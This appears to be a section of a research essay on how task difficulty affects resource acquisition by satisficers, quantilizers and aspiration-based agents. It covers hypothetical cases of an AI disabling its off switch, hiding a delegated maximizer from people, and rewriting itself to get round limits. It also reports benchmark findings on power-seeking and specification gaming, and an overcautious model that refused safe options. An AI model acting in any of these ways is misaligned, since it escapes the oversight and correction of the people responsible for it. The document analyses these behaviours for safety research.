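A single ratio of difficulty to capability isn't enough to describe these effects. With a target of 3, the original six-step agent and the one that triples its capacity both face a relative difficulty of 0.5. If they want to finish in the fewest steps, the original agent is indifferent to investing, while the other strictly prefers it. At a relative difficulty of 10, the original agent can't succeed, and the other can succeed only by investing.

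The missing quantity is how much the agent could achieve by acquiring resources. Write $V^{+}(e)$ for the highest level that any resource-acquiring plan can reach from endowment $e$, after allowing for the time, cost and risk of acquisition. For goals measured in output, the agent's opportunity to benefit from more resources is

$$r = \frac{V^{+}(e)}{V(e)}.$$

Relative difficulty, $d$, measures the agent's need for resources. If $d$ is at most 1, whether it acquires resources depends on its selection rule. If $d$ is above 1 but no higher than $r$, the agent has to acquire them. If $d$ is above both 1 and $r$, the agent has no good-enough plan. For goals measured in expected utility, one compares $t$ directly with $V(e)$ and $V^{+}(e)$.

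In the original six-step model, $r$ is 32/6, or about 5.3. Doubling the starting capacity halves $d$ for any given target and leaves $r$ unchanged. If each investment triples capacity instead of doubling it, $d$ stays the same and $r$ rises to 40.5. For the nurse, whose equipment doesn't make the hours pass faster, $r$ is only 5/6, because any plan that spends an hour on equipment covers at most five of the six hours. In the original model, $r$ falls to about 2.7 if each investment carries a 10% risk of being halted and the agent needs an 80% chance of success.

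More capability reduces the need for resources only if the goal stays the same. If developers double an agent's starting capacity and raise its target from 7 to 14, $d$ is still 7/6 and the agent still has to invest. If they also make it better at acquiring resources, it can reach some targets that were previously impossible, but only by acquiring resources.

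## Can an easy goal still lead a satisficer to acquire resources without limit?

Even an easy goal with a definite end might keep an agent working and gathering resources for as long as it can. This long-standing worry applies directly to maximizers. A satisficer doesn't need to keep going indefinitely, but its definition allows it to.

### Goals that are easy but never certain

In *AI Alignment*, a talk at Stanford, Yudkowsky (2016) used an example from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice. Mickey Mouse tells a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick keeps adding water until it floods the workshop.

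Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* turns the story into a decision problem. The broomstick gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m., and 0 otherwise. The goal concerns one object for a limited time, and no outcome is worth more than 1. But a sensible agent is never completely certain about a matter of fact (Cromwell's rule). Even if the cauldron looks full, the broomstick's cameras or memory might be faulty. Each extra bucket makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full, so a broomstick that maximizes expected utility keeps fetching them. The deadline limits how long this goes on, but not how many helpers the broomstick recruits before then.

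Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes the same problem with the goal of painting a single car pink. A maximizer prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car to one with a 0.999 chance. If there is always a slightly better plan that takes slightly more energy, the maximizer will use all the energy it can get.

Asking for an exact amount doesn't make a maximizer stop. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers an AI that has to make a fixed number of paperclips, or a number within some range. It has no reason to make too many, but it can always check again that it has made enough. In a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher describes how the AI might build a huge computer to make sure it hasn't failed in some obscure way.

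The essay *Chaining the evil genie* is more optimistic. It suggests that an AI with access to a paperclip factory and the goal of building exactly one paperclip would have no reason to subjugate humanity when "the machine is right there". Its proposed safeguard is a utility function that gives no extra benefit for exceeding the target. The broomstick already has such a function, so the safeguard isn't enough for a maximizer that cares about nothing else.

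An easy goal may be enough to prevent unlimited resource acquisition if effort reduces the agent's utility even slightly. Suppose success is worth one unit of utility, and each attempt has an independent 90% chance of working but uses up a millionth of a unit. The sixth attempt raises the chance of success by nine millionths and the seventh by only 0.9 millionths, so a maximizer stops at six. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, similarly suggests that short time horizons and goals that take little effort make investment in infrastructure less worthwhile than direct work. But the penalty has to cover everything the agent might use. If the broomstick loses utility for each bucket it carries but not for the buckets its helpers carry, it has a reason to recruit helpers.

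### What a threshold changes

A broomstick that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 can stop without a penalty for effort. Arbital explains that it can find a plan that is reasonably sure to fill the cauldron, carry it out and do nothing more. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success is no more acceptable to it than one with a 0.96 chance.

However, flooding the workshop also meets the threshold, and so does filling the cauldron and then destroying the world after 1 p.m. Arbital adds that the agent's internal processes matter. A broomstick might accept 0.95 overall and still contain a process that tries to maximize its memory efficiency. That process could benefit from more hardware no matter how easy the main task was.

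The threshold also works badly if utility has no upper limit. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose threshold is 9. It accepts a 90% chance of ten paperclips. A commenter pointed out that it would also accept a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, because the expected number is 10. If paperclips after the ninth add no utility, that gamble has almost no expected utility and the agent rejects it. A safer design therefore has both a limit on utility and a threshold below that limit. When success has utility 1 and failure has utility 0, the threshold is the required probability of success.

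Designers might also want the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold after it has acted, so that it would notice a leak in the cauldron. A commenter on Armstrong's post warned that such an agent could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because its estimate could never fall without new information. It might be better to require the agent to inspect the cauldron once, at 12:30, and refill it if necessary.

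### Certainty as a form of difficulty

How much certainty the agent needs can turn an easy task into a hard one. Suppose an agent has to get a message to someone who cannot reply. Each attempt has an independent 90% chance of getting through, and the agent has time for six. After $n$ attempts, the probability that at least one message has arrived is

$$P_n = 1 - 0.1^n.$$

| Required probability | Attempts needed | Possible with six attempts? |
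|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | Yes |
| 95% | 2 | Yes |
| 99.9% | 3 | Yes |
| 99.9999% | 6 | Yes |
| 99.99999% | 7 | No |

Each attempt cuts the chance of failure to a tenth of what it was, which adds another 9 to the probability of success, so requiring more certainty is like setting a higher target for output. If the agent can use a step to double the number of messages it sends in each later step, this is the six-step model with messages as output. A 95% requirement is then a target of two messages, and a 99.99999% requirement is a target of seven, which the agent can reach only by investing.

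High certainty is cheap in this example because the attempts fail independently. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has the wrong address, in which case none of its messages will arrive. The probability of success after $n$ attempts is then

$$P_n = 0.99\,(1 - 0.1^n).$$

Two attempts still give 98%, which meets a 95% requirement. But sending more messages can no longer meet a 99.5% requirement, which three attempts would otherwise meet. The agent has to check the address, and it may need access to records it doesn't have. Doubts about its own cameras or memory could have the same effect, because repeating a check with a faulty camera may repeat the mistake.

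If the required probability is exactly 1, Cromwell's rule implies that no plan is good enough. An agent that then gives up does no harm, but one that falls back on the best plan available behaves like a maximizer, even if the task is to paint one car.

People disagree about whether real systems would pursue certainty this far. In *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* (2026), Jemal Young argues that current models satisfice and do not seem to reason about minimizing uncertainty. A commenter replied that the models stop mostly because of limited capabilities, such as trouble with long contexts, and that more capable models with the same values would maximize. If Young is right, a more capable model with a simple task and plenty of spare computing power will finish and stop, but if the commenter is right, it will keep checking its work.

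### Building or becoming a maximizer

A satisficer doesn't have to pursue a goal itself. It can build a maximizer to do the job, or rewrite its own program to become one. Armstrong's argument is that, for a given utility function $U$,

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximizer of } U \text{ exists}] \ge \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}],$$

apart from cases where other agents penalize maximizers. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. So if a satisficer has a good-enough strategy, becoming a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the strategy should be good enough too. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers find an extremely reliable way to ban this.

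He argued that becoming a maximizer is the easier option if the original strategy is complicated and self-transformation is simple. If a robot has to paint a car pink and already has the car, a brush and the paint, its original strategy isn't complicated.

The earlier weighting of plans by length shows how much this matters. Suppose a direct plan takes $\ell$ bits to write down, a plan to hand the task to a maximizer takes $m$ bits, and both are equally likely to succeed. The odds of drawing the hand-off plan rather than the direct one are

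$$2^{\,\ell - m}.$$

Under this weighting, delegation is mostly a problem for hard tasks, because direct plans tend to get longer as tasks get harder, while handing over a task takes roughly the same instructions whatever the task is. If the direct plan takes 20 bits and the hand-off takes 50, the odds of a hand-off are about one in a billion. If a harder task requires a direct plan of 80 bits, the odds are about a billion to one in favour of the hand-off.

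This reply is weak because the hand-off plan may be short. Arbital notes that at many stages of an agent's thinking, taking the highest-ranked solution is as easy as taking a random high-ranked one. If becoming a maximizer takes only five bits, the odds favour it by more than 30,000 to one even for the 20-bit task. Whether an easy task is safe then depends on how readily the agent can modify itself, as well as on how hard the task is.

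Bostrom's version of the problem doesn't require the hand-off to be especially simple. He imagines an AI that stops searching when it finds a plan with a 95% chance of success. The first such plan it thinks of might be to do whatever maximizes the probability of success. Danaher couldn't tell whether such outlandish possibilities would become probable in an advanced AI. The threshold permits this plan, but Bostrom's scenario gives no reason to expect the AI to think of it first.

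Even a rare hand-off could be a serious problem, because a maximizer may acquire resources without limit. If an agent hands off to a maximizer once in a billion easy tasks, a million such tasks carry a 0.1% chance of producing at least one maximizer. At a rate of once in a million tasks, the chance is 63%.

A rule that favours the plan with the least effort could make delegation more common. Arbital compares the agent to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work. Building the AI takes limited effort, but nothing limits the effort the AI then puts in. Similarly, a six-step agent that avoids investing could still build a helper that invests five times. Arbital therefore proposes that optimization by anything the agent creates should count against the agent's own limit.

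A helper that isn't a maximizer can also cause trouble. One commenter on Armstrong's post mentioned self-replicating machines that make paperclips. Another was more worried about helpers that gather resources, since they might keep doing so unsupervised after the satisficer had met its threshold.

### When a satisficer has to change

Several commenters asked why a satisficer would become a maximizer if it could already meet its threshold. One reply was that becoming a maximizer would itself meet the threshold, which makes the change acceptable to the satisficer but not necessary.

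A commenter called BruceyB found a case where a satisficer must become a maximizer to reach its threshold. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, takes part in a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down to get 10 instead. Sally would accept the 9, so her expected winnings before the toss are 8.5. A maximizer would turn down the 9 to get 10, so its expected winnings are 9. Sally can therefore reach her threshold only by rewriting herself as a maximizer before the toss.

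The example depends on a demanding threshold. Sally can get 8.5 paperclips without changing, and no strategy, even a maximizer's, can get her more than 9. She therefore has to change only if her threshold is above 8.5 and no higher than 9.

She could also avoid rewriting herself by committing, before the toss, to a complete strategy that includes refusing the 9. Armstrong accepted this but concluded that a satisficer that chooses this way would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. That is true with a threshold of 9, because only the best strategy meets it. But another commenter pointed out that when several strategies meet the threshold, the agent can still use its original rule to choose among them. With a threshold of 8.5, Sally could commit to either accepting or refusing the 9.

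The remaining difficulty is that a satisficer has no objection to becoming a maximizer. Arbital calls satisficing reflectively consistent, because a satisficer can approve of building another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because it can also approve of building a maximizer. Arbital considers quantilizers more promising. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, and it isn't equally content to become a maximizer.

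People's resistance may also make delegation unacceptable to a satisficer. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a satisficer might make modest demands because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. As with risky investments in the six-step model, a 10% chance that someone notices the maximizer and stops the project would rule out delegation for an agent that requires a 95% chance of success, while painting the car directly could still be acceptable. But delegation would become acceptable again if the agent believed it could hide the maximizer well enough.

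### Fetching coffee and staying switched on

A goal can be too easy to require more resources but still require self-preservation. In Stuart Russell's example, which Tarsney repeats, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot that already has a cup and a coffee machine doesn't need more resources, but it must keep working until it delivers the coffee.

Tarsney explains why survival is more clearly useful to an agent than resources are. A destroyed agent can no longer affect the world, while a surviving agent can usually produce the same result by doing nothing, so survival doesn't take away any of its options. He considers the case for resources weaker because it assumes that they help with any goal the agent might have.

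This gives a satisficer two separate limits. Let $V_{\text{off}}$ be the level the agent would reach if someone switched it off now. The agent needs to stay on if its threshold $t$ is above $V_{\text{off}}$, and it needs to acquire resources only if $t$ is above $V(e)$. If doing nothing would give the same result as being switched off, $V_{\text{off}}$ is no higher than $V(e)$. In the six-step model, $V_{\text{off}}$ is 0 at the start and $V(e)$ is 6, so the agent needs to stay on for any target from 1 to 6 but doesn't need to invest. There are exceptions, such as Gallow's example of an agent whose only goal is to destroy itself.

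Needing to stay on doesn't always mean having to resist being switched off. Suppose the robot has a probability $p$ of delivering the coffee if people leave it alone, and a probability $q$ of being switched off first. It can accept the risk of shutdown if

$$(1-q)\,p \ge t, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad q \le 1 - \frac{t}{p}.$$

If $p$ is 99% and the robot requires a 90% chance of success, it can accept a 9% risk of shutdown. If it requires 95%, it can accept only a 4% risk, and if it requires 99%, it can't accept any. A maximizer has a reason to reduce the risk in all three cases, although the drawbacks of doing so may outweigh the benefit.

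If the risk is too high, the robot may still have a harmless way to reduce the effect of a shutdown. Suppose the robot requires a 95% chance of success, and there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off. If it does nothing about this risk, its chance of success is 89%. But if it can ask a second robot to take over after a shutdown, and that robot would have an 80% chance of success, the overall chance rises to 97%. Disabling its own off switch would also meet the threshold, so the outcome again depends on how the robot chooses among good-enough plans.

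The length of the task also matters. A robot that takes five minutes to fetch one cup of coffee may face almost no risk of shutdown. But if a robot has to supply an office with coffee for a year and faces a 1% risk of permanent shutdown each week, it has only a 59% chance of lasting the year. To have a 95% chance, it would have to reduce the weekly risk to just under 0.1% or arrange for a replacement, even if making the coffee required no extra equipment.

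## How do quantilizers and aspiration-based agents behave as the task gets harder?

Harder tasks leave less room for caution in both quantilizers and aspiration-based agents. These two designs for mild optimization restrict the choice among good-enough plans, which a satisficer's threshold leaves open. An aspiration-based agent aims for a range of results with both a lower and an upper limit, and it uses safety criteria to choose among the actions that keep that range within reach.

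### The quantilizer's guarantee

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, which could, as MIRI suggests in its summary of the paper, weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution and draws one action at random from that fraction. It imitates the base distribution if $q$ is 1 and becomes a maximizer limited to actions that the base distribution includes as $q$ approaches 0.

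Discarding everything outside the top fraction $q$ multiplies the probability of each remaining action by $1/q$. The quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ of taking an action $a$ is therefore at most $\gamma(a)/q$. Now let $c(a)$ be any cost that is never negative, including one that the designers haven't thought of. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]}{q}.$$

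If actions drawn from the base distribution cause €1 of damage on average, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ causes at most €10 on average. Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same limit on average damage achieves a higher expected utility.

The designers don't have to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares the base to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe. But suppose the heap has 1,000 apples and only ten are large enough for a recipe. If the rotten apple is one of those ten, picking only from them raises the chance of getting it from 0.1% to 10%.

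### How difficulty loosens the bound

Suppose the goal is pass-or-fail and a fraction $p$ of base actions achieves it. If $q$ is at most $p$, every action in the top fraction succeeds. If $q$ is larger, the top fraction contains all the successful actions and some failures. The chance of success is therefore

$$P(\text{success}) = \min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right).$$

A quantilizer succeeds reliably only if $q \le p$, so the tightest bound available on its expected cost is $1/p$ times the base distribution's expected cost. Accepting a 50% chance of success only halves that multiplier, whereas the multiplier grows tenfold if base actions achieve the goal a tenth as often.

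The table shows the multiplier $1/p$ in the six-step model for a base of coin-flip plans and for a base of plans from the cautious agent, which invests with probability 1/10 at each step.

| Target $g$ | Successful coin-flip plans, of 64 | Multiplier, coin-flip base | Multiplier, cautious base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 50 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| 7 | 44 | 1.45 | 3.06 |
| 11 | 24 | 2.67 | 24.6 |
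| 17 | 10 | 6.4 | 300 |
| 32 | 2 | 32 | 11,111 |

A target of 7 is the lowest that requires investment, but the coin-flip multiplier hardly changes there because coin-flip plans already invest so often. The bound depends on how rarely the base distribution succeeds, which is different from relative difficulty.

The bound is exact when all the harm comes from plans that succeed. For example, suppose only the run IIIIIW does harm. The coin-flip base produces it one time in 64. A quantilizer with $q = p$ chooses it one time in 44 at $g = 7$ and half the time at $g = 32$. The cautious base has larger multipliers but starts from a much smaller risk. It produces IIIIIW nine times in a million, and the quantilizer raises this to 10% at $g = 32$.

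The bound can be very loose for harms that are common in the base distribution. Coin-flip plans invest three times on average in a six-step run. The successful ones average 2.9 investments at $g = 7$ and 4.5 at $g = 32$, where the bound is 96.

Designers can instead keep $q$ fixed and accept more failures. With $q = 1/2$ and the coin-flip base, expected costs are at most twice those of the base, but the chance of success falls to 75% at $g = 11$, 31% at $g = 17$ and 6% at $g = 32$. Arbital raises a similar concern, that a quantilizer would not reach good long-run outcomes if they were very improbable to begin with.

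The bound also depends on what counts as one action. Suppose the agent applies $q = 1/2$ to each coin flip separately instead of to the whole plan. The better half of a choice between working and investing is the better move, so the agent always makes it and becomes a maximizer. A run with a probability of 1 in 64 becomes certain, because its probability doubles six times. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

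### Human and uniform base distributions

When $q = p$, the quantilizer draws from the base distribution conditioned on success. Success-conditioned convergence describes this case, with the base supplying the weights. The agent therefore acquires resources as often as successful base actions do. At $g = 6$, for example, it invests first in 98% of cases with the coin-tossing base and 43% with the cautious one. At $g = 7$ it always invests, but it invests exactly once in 9% of cases with the coin-tossing base and 72% with the cautious one.

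Lowering $q$ below $p$ has no effect if all successes have the same utility and the agent breaks ties in proportion to the base, as the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* requires. If utility is instead the amount of output, lowering $q$ restricts the agent to more productive plans. A quantilizer with $q = 2/64$ draws from the two most productive coin-flip plans and invests four or five times, even when its owners need only one unit.

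A quantilizer with a uniform base has the same general tendency towards power as the other decision rules that Turner and Tadepalli studied. In their Pac-Man example, an agent with $q = 1/2$ and equal base weights on death, the cherry and the apple chooses a fruit two thirds of the time, averaged over the permutations of utility. If the base instead puts 80% on death and 10% on each fruit, the average chance of choosing a fruit falls to 20%, and the chance is at most 40% under any single permutation.

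Using human actions as the base distribution could help in the same way. MIRI argues that if people rarely seize control of resources, a quantilizer will be less likely to do so too. How much less likely depends on the task. Suppose one human plan in a million seizes resources illegally, and such plans always achieve the goal. If half of all human plans achieve the goal, a quantilizer with $q = p$ seizes resources in two of every million tries. If only one human plan in 100,000 achieves it, the quantilizer seizes resources in one of every ten tries.

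A human base distribution also doesn't prevent resource acquisition in general. Nearly everyone who builds a billion-dollar company raises money and hires people, so a quantilizer that succeeds by imitating them will do the same. The advantage is that it will mostly use the means that successful people use, such as loans and contracts.

Such a base is hard to get, and *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from. Designers could train a model on records of what people do, but quantilizing could also multiply the model's errors by up to $1/q$. If the model mistakenly gives a harmful plan a probability of one in a million, a $q$ of one in 100,000 can raise this to 10%. Quantilizing can likewise raise the probability of delegating to a maximizer, which is low under a human base. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to build other quantilizers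 when it improves itself or creates new agents.

### When the guarantee holds

The guarantee covers costs that the agent's utility function leaves out, but it doesn't cover benefits that the function leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the designer's true reward into an explicit part $U$, which the agent knows, and an implicit part, which it doesn't. Human demonstrations lose at most $k$ on average through the implicit part. If the implicit part is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true reward is at least

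$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

Suppose $k$ is 0.1, the best half of the demonstrations have an average explicit reward of 5, and the best 1% have an average of 8. Aiming higher by lowering $q$ from 0.5 to 0.01 then reduces the guaranteed reward from 4.8 to −2.

Carey shows that a quantilizer has the best guarantee when the explicit reward overestimates performance like this. When the reward underestimates performance, either plain imitation or plain optimization has a better guarantee. If errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee, because ordinary actions may have large good and bad side effects that cancel out on average. Choosing only some of those actions can keep the bad effects while losing the good ones.

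Carey also ran experiments on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. In each, a reinforcement learner trained on a flawed score exploited the flaw. The hopper, for instance, earned its score by leaning forward, and it fell over. Quantilizers earned more true reward than these learners on all three tasks. However, they did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and pinball tasks, and substantially better only on the hopper task with $q = 0.01$. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. A small $q$ also leaves little data to learn from. The best 1% of Carey's 380 pinball recordings, for example, is about four games.

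A related bound shows how a more demanding threshold can backfire. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that chooses at random among states whose observed reward is at least $\delta$. In some of these states the observed reward is wrong and the true reward is zero. If $m$ of the $n$ states above the threshold are corrupt in this way, the agent's average true reward is at least

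$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right).$$

Suppose there are 1,000 states with observed rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the top ten are corrupt. The guarantee is 0.49 at a threshold of 0.5 and peaks at 0.81 when the threshold is 0.9. It falls back to 0.49 at 0.98 and to zero at 0.99, where only corrupt states remain. *Embedded Agency* warns about parameters like this threshold, which seem to improve performance as one raises them until the agent fails, possibly suddenly.

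*When to use quantilization* accordingly treats the method as a candidate for tasks where it is enough to do better than a person by a small factor. For fully general, autonomous tasks, whose downstream effects may be very good or very bad, it finds imitation safer in theory, although imitating human reasoning mostly makes thinking faster rather than better.

### Aspiration-based agents

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, do away with ranking actions by a single utility. The user chooses one or more evaluation metrics and specifies which expected totals are acceptable. The acceptable totals form the aspiration set. In their example, an agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, for at most €1 each. With $o$ oranges, $a$ apples and a total cost of $c$, the aspiration set is

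$$\{(o,a,c) : o,a \ge 0,\; c \le o + a = 10\}.$$

Buying twelve oranges would be a failure here, whereas a satisficer with a threshold of ten would accept it.

The agent uses a model of its environment to work out which expected totals remain feasible after each possible action. At each step it chooses an action and gives it a target within that action's feasible range. After seeing the result, it sets a new target for the remaining steps, so that its gains so far and the new target add up to an acceptable total on average. If an action's target is too low or too high, the agent can randomize between that action and one that compensates for it. Dima and colleagues prove that this procedure meets the aspiration if the model is correct and the aspiration was feasible at the start.

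In the six-step model, suppose the aspiration is an expected output of exactly 6. Working first leaves totals from 1 to 17 feasible, and investing first leaves totals from 0 to 32, so the agent can do either. If it works first, it then aims for 5 over the remaining steps. With an aspiration of 20, it has to invest first with probability at least 1/5. With an aspiration of 32, it has to invest in each of the first four steps. The agent therefore has less freedom to choose safe actions as its target approaches its maximum possible output.

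An upper limit on output doesn't limit resources. The agent could invest five times, reaching a capacity of 32, and then in the last step work with probability 3/16 and otherwise invest again. Its expected output would still be exactly 6. The user can add the number of investments as a second metric, but limiting only the average still allows gambles. An agent limited to one investment on average can work at every step in three quarters of its runs and invest four times in the remaining quarter. Its expected output is then 12.5, although a run with a single investment produces at most 10.

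Dima and colleagues' method lets users limit the probabilities of events, which avoids this problem. A user could require at least a 95% chance of reaching the target and at most a 1% chance of investing more than once. Targets up to 10 are then feasible, but a target of 11 is not because reaching it always takes at least two investments.

Where several actions fit the aspiration, Dima and colleagues suggest further criteria for choosing among them. One is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, and which they loosely connect with power-seeking. When each action has only one possible result, disordering potential is the logarithm of the number of possible futures. In the six-step model, working and investing score the same, since either leaves 32 possible futures. If any capacity above 1 gave the agent four possible moves per step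 instead of two, investing first would leave 1,024 possible futures and working first only 342, so the criterion would favour working.

A second criterion favours actions similar to a default policy, which might come from observing people. Dima and colleagues advise against simply minimizing any of these measures, since that would be another form of extreme optimization. They prefer to choose actions at random, with low-scoring actions more likely. In the example with 1,024 and 342 futures, a moderate setting would make working about three times as likely as investing. But these criteria have no effect when a hard target leaves only one feasible action.

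### When the target is out of reach

Dima and colleagues' guarantee applies only to feasible aspirations, so designers have to decide separately what the agent should do if no plan meets its target. Simon thought that people may lower their aspirations in this situation, and Shinriki and colleagues tested the effect of doing so in their November 2026 study. Their simulated agent had an aspiration level of 1 and chose repeatedly among eight options with unknown chances of reward, none of which could be expected to meet that level. When the level stayed fixed, the agent's losses relative to always choosing the best option grew linearly.

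For example, suppose two options pay off 70% and 50% of the time. The rule settles where each option's share of the trials times its shortfall from the aspiration level is equal. With shortfalls of 0.3 and 0.5, the better option gets 62.5% of the trials and the worse one 37.5%. For as long as the agent runs, its average payoff per trial is therefore 0.075 lower than if it always chose the better option.

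Shinriki and colleagues' remedy lowers the level once there is enough evidence that the other options are worse. With these two averages, the level stays at 1 after five trials of the worse option, then falls to 0.74 after 20 trials and 0.70 after 50. In their comparison, lowering the level led to smaller losses than SAT-UCB<sup>+</sup>, a satisficing method that falls back on a standard optimizing rule when no option seems good enough.

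If an agent can acquire resources, how far it lowers its target affects whether it still needs to acquire them. If the six-step agent can't produce 33 units and lowers its target to 32, it still has to invest at least four times and has in effect become a maximizer. It has to lower the target to 6 before investment becomes unnecessary. An agent that keeps exploring instead of lowering its target may find new ways to get resources, which the agents in Shinriki and colleagues' simulations could not do.

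The economist Reinhard Selten's aspiration adaptation theory offers a more selective way to lower goals. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) applies it in a small language model that approves or rejects actions proposed by other software. If no option meets all its goals, the model lowers a designated secondary goal, such as speed of recovery after a security incident, one step at a time. It never lowers any goal below a set minimum, and it rejects all the options if each falls short of at least one minimum.

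In a test with 80 cases where every option was destructive, Hegelich and colleagues' model refused every time, while a version that had to pick an option never refused. A simpler version with an added refusal option also refused every time, so the theory wasn't needed for that result. The theory made a difference when the experimenters changed the floors. The simpler version never adapted, while Hegelich and colleagues' model adapted in 24 of 48 pairs of cases. Their model was also overcautious, refusing 29% of the time when a safe option was available, compared with 12.5% for the simpler version.

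General-purpose language models may need firm instructions before they quit a task. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) describes tests in which agents had that option. Explicit permission to quit had a limited effect unless the instructions also stressed safety. When they did, GPT-4o quit 58% of the time, and its average safety score rose from 0.9 to 1.9 out of 3. Most models became only slightly less helpful, apparently because the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway.

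### Easy, hard and impossible tasks compared

The table shows how the designs behave at three targets in the six-step model. The quantilizers use coin-flip plans as their base and treat the target as pass-or-fail. The aspiration-based agents accept any expected output between the target and 10 units above it, and the second is allowed to invest at most once.

| Design | Easy: 3 | Hard: 32 | Impossible: 33 |
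|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, $q = 1/2$ | Always succeeds; costs at most 2 times the base's | Succeeds 6% of the time; costs at most 2 times the base's | Imitates the base |
| Quantilizer, $q = p$ | Always succeeds; costs at most 1.07 times the base's | Always succeeds; costs at most 32 times the base's | Undefined, since $p = 0$ |
| Aspiration-based agent | Feasible with or without investing | Feasible only with four or five investments | Infeasible |
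| Aspiration-based agent, at most one investment | Feasible with or without investing | Infeasible | Infeasible |

For the easy target, the quantilizers still invest 87% of the time before succeeding, because most successful coin-flip plans include investing. An aspiration-based agent could avoid investing if its safety criteria favoured working. For the hard target, the designs succeed less often, allow higher costs or acquire more resources. The agent with a strict limit on investments can't attempt the hard target.

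On the impossible target, the quantilizer with $q = 1/2$ has no successful plans to favour, so it invests three times on average and achieves nothing. Its designers could avoid this by letting it stop when no plan can succeed. One simple way to build a quantilizer with $q = p$ is to draw plans from the base until one passes a check, which takes 32 draws on average for a target of 32. For a target of 33, the search would never end without a limit on the number of draws. With a limit of 100, the agent almost always finds a plan that produces 32 units, and if the target is 33 it stops without carrying out any plan.

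## What do tests and uses of current AI models show?

Nobody seems to have tested the claim about easy and hard goals directly on a current AI model. The closest experiments compare short tasks with long ones, or tasks a model can complete within the rules with tasks it can't. Many others measure cheating, which a model can do without acquiring resources.

### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would give one model the same goal at several levels of difficulty and count resource acquisition separately from cheating. Suppose experimenters give the translating agent, which can finish 200 pages in a week, a week to translate 50, 100, 200 or 400 pages. The agent can buy more computing power with approval, take computing credits from another team, or mark untranslated pages as finished. The first two acquire resources, and the third is cheating. If the claim is right, few of the runs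 that succeed at 50 pages will acquire more computing power, while every run that actually translates 400 pages will.

The experimenters would have to know how hard each version is before the agent starts. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) argues for estimating difficulty in advance, partly because models may exploit shortcuts on tasks near the limit of their ability.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine all these features. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) sets three levels of difficulty for each of six tasks, but it measures manipulation and defines a harder task as one whose surroundings resist manipulation more. InstrumentalEval, a 2025 test by Yufei He and colleagues, is closer to the subject. According to *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), it has six subtasks based on the classic convergent drives, and a judge model scores each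 response from 0 to 1. The main result is the share of responses that score above 0.5, which doesn't show how a model's behaviour changes as one goal gets harder.

### Longer and shorter tasks

The closest thing to a direct test is a benchmark in which language models administer a Linux computer. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven models a series of ten tasks, such as setting up a remote-login service, and repeated the series ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for 2,800 tasks in total. A judge model looked for power-seeking, including resource acquisition, and separately for specification gaming, which means passing a task's checks while defeating its purpose. It flagged power-seeking in 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed in 40 of them, or 1.4% of the total.

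Azarm and colleagues used the number of turns a model took as a stand-in for difficulty. The rate of power-seeking was 1.0% in tasks that took five turns or fewer and 8.7% in tasks that took 16 to 20. Specification gaming rose less, from 1.9% in the easiest group to 5.0% in the hardest. The link between turns and power-seeking remained when they compared attempts at the same task. But it was clear in only some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, and absent in others, including Claude Opus 4.6.

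The number of turns is a poor measure of difficulty because a longer attempt also gives a model more chances to do something unnecessary. The same effect raised the investing share in the six-step model even when investment was useless. With a constant risk per turn, the rate after 18 turns would be about 6% if the short tasks averaged three turns. If they averaged two, it would be 8.6%, which would account for nearly the whole increase.

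The causation may also be reversed, since unnecessary steps take up turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro often finished a task and started the next one on the list without waiting for instructions. The judge counted this as power-seeking, but Azarm and colleagues think much of it was hallucination.

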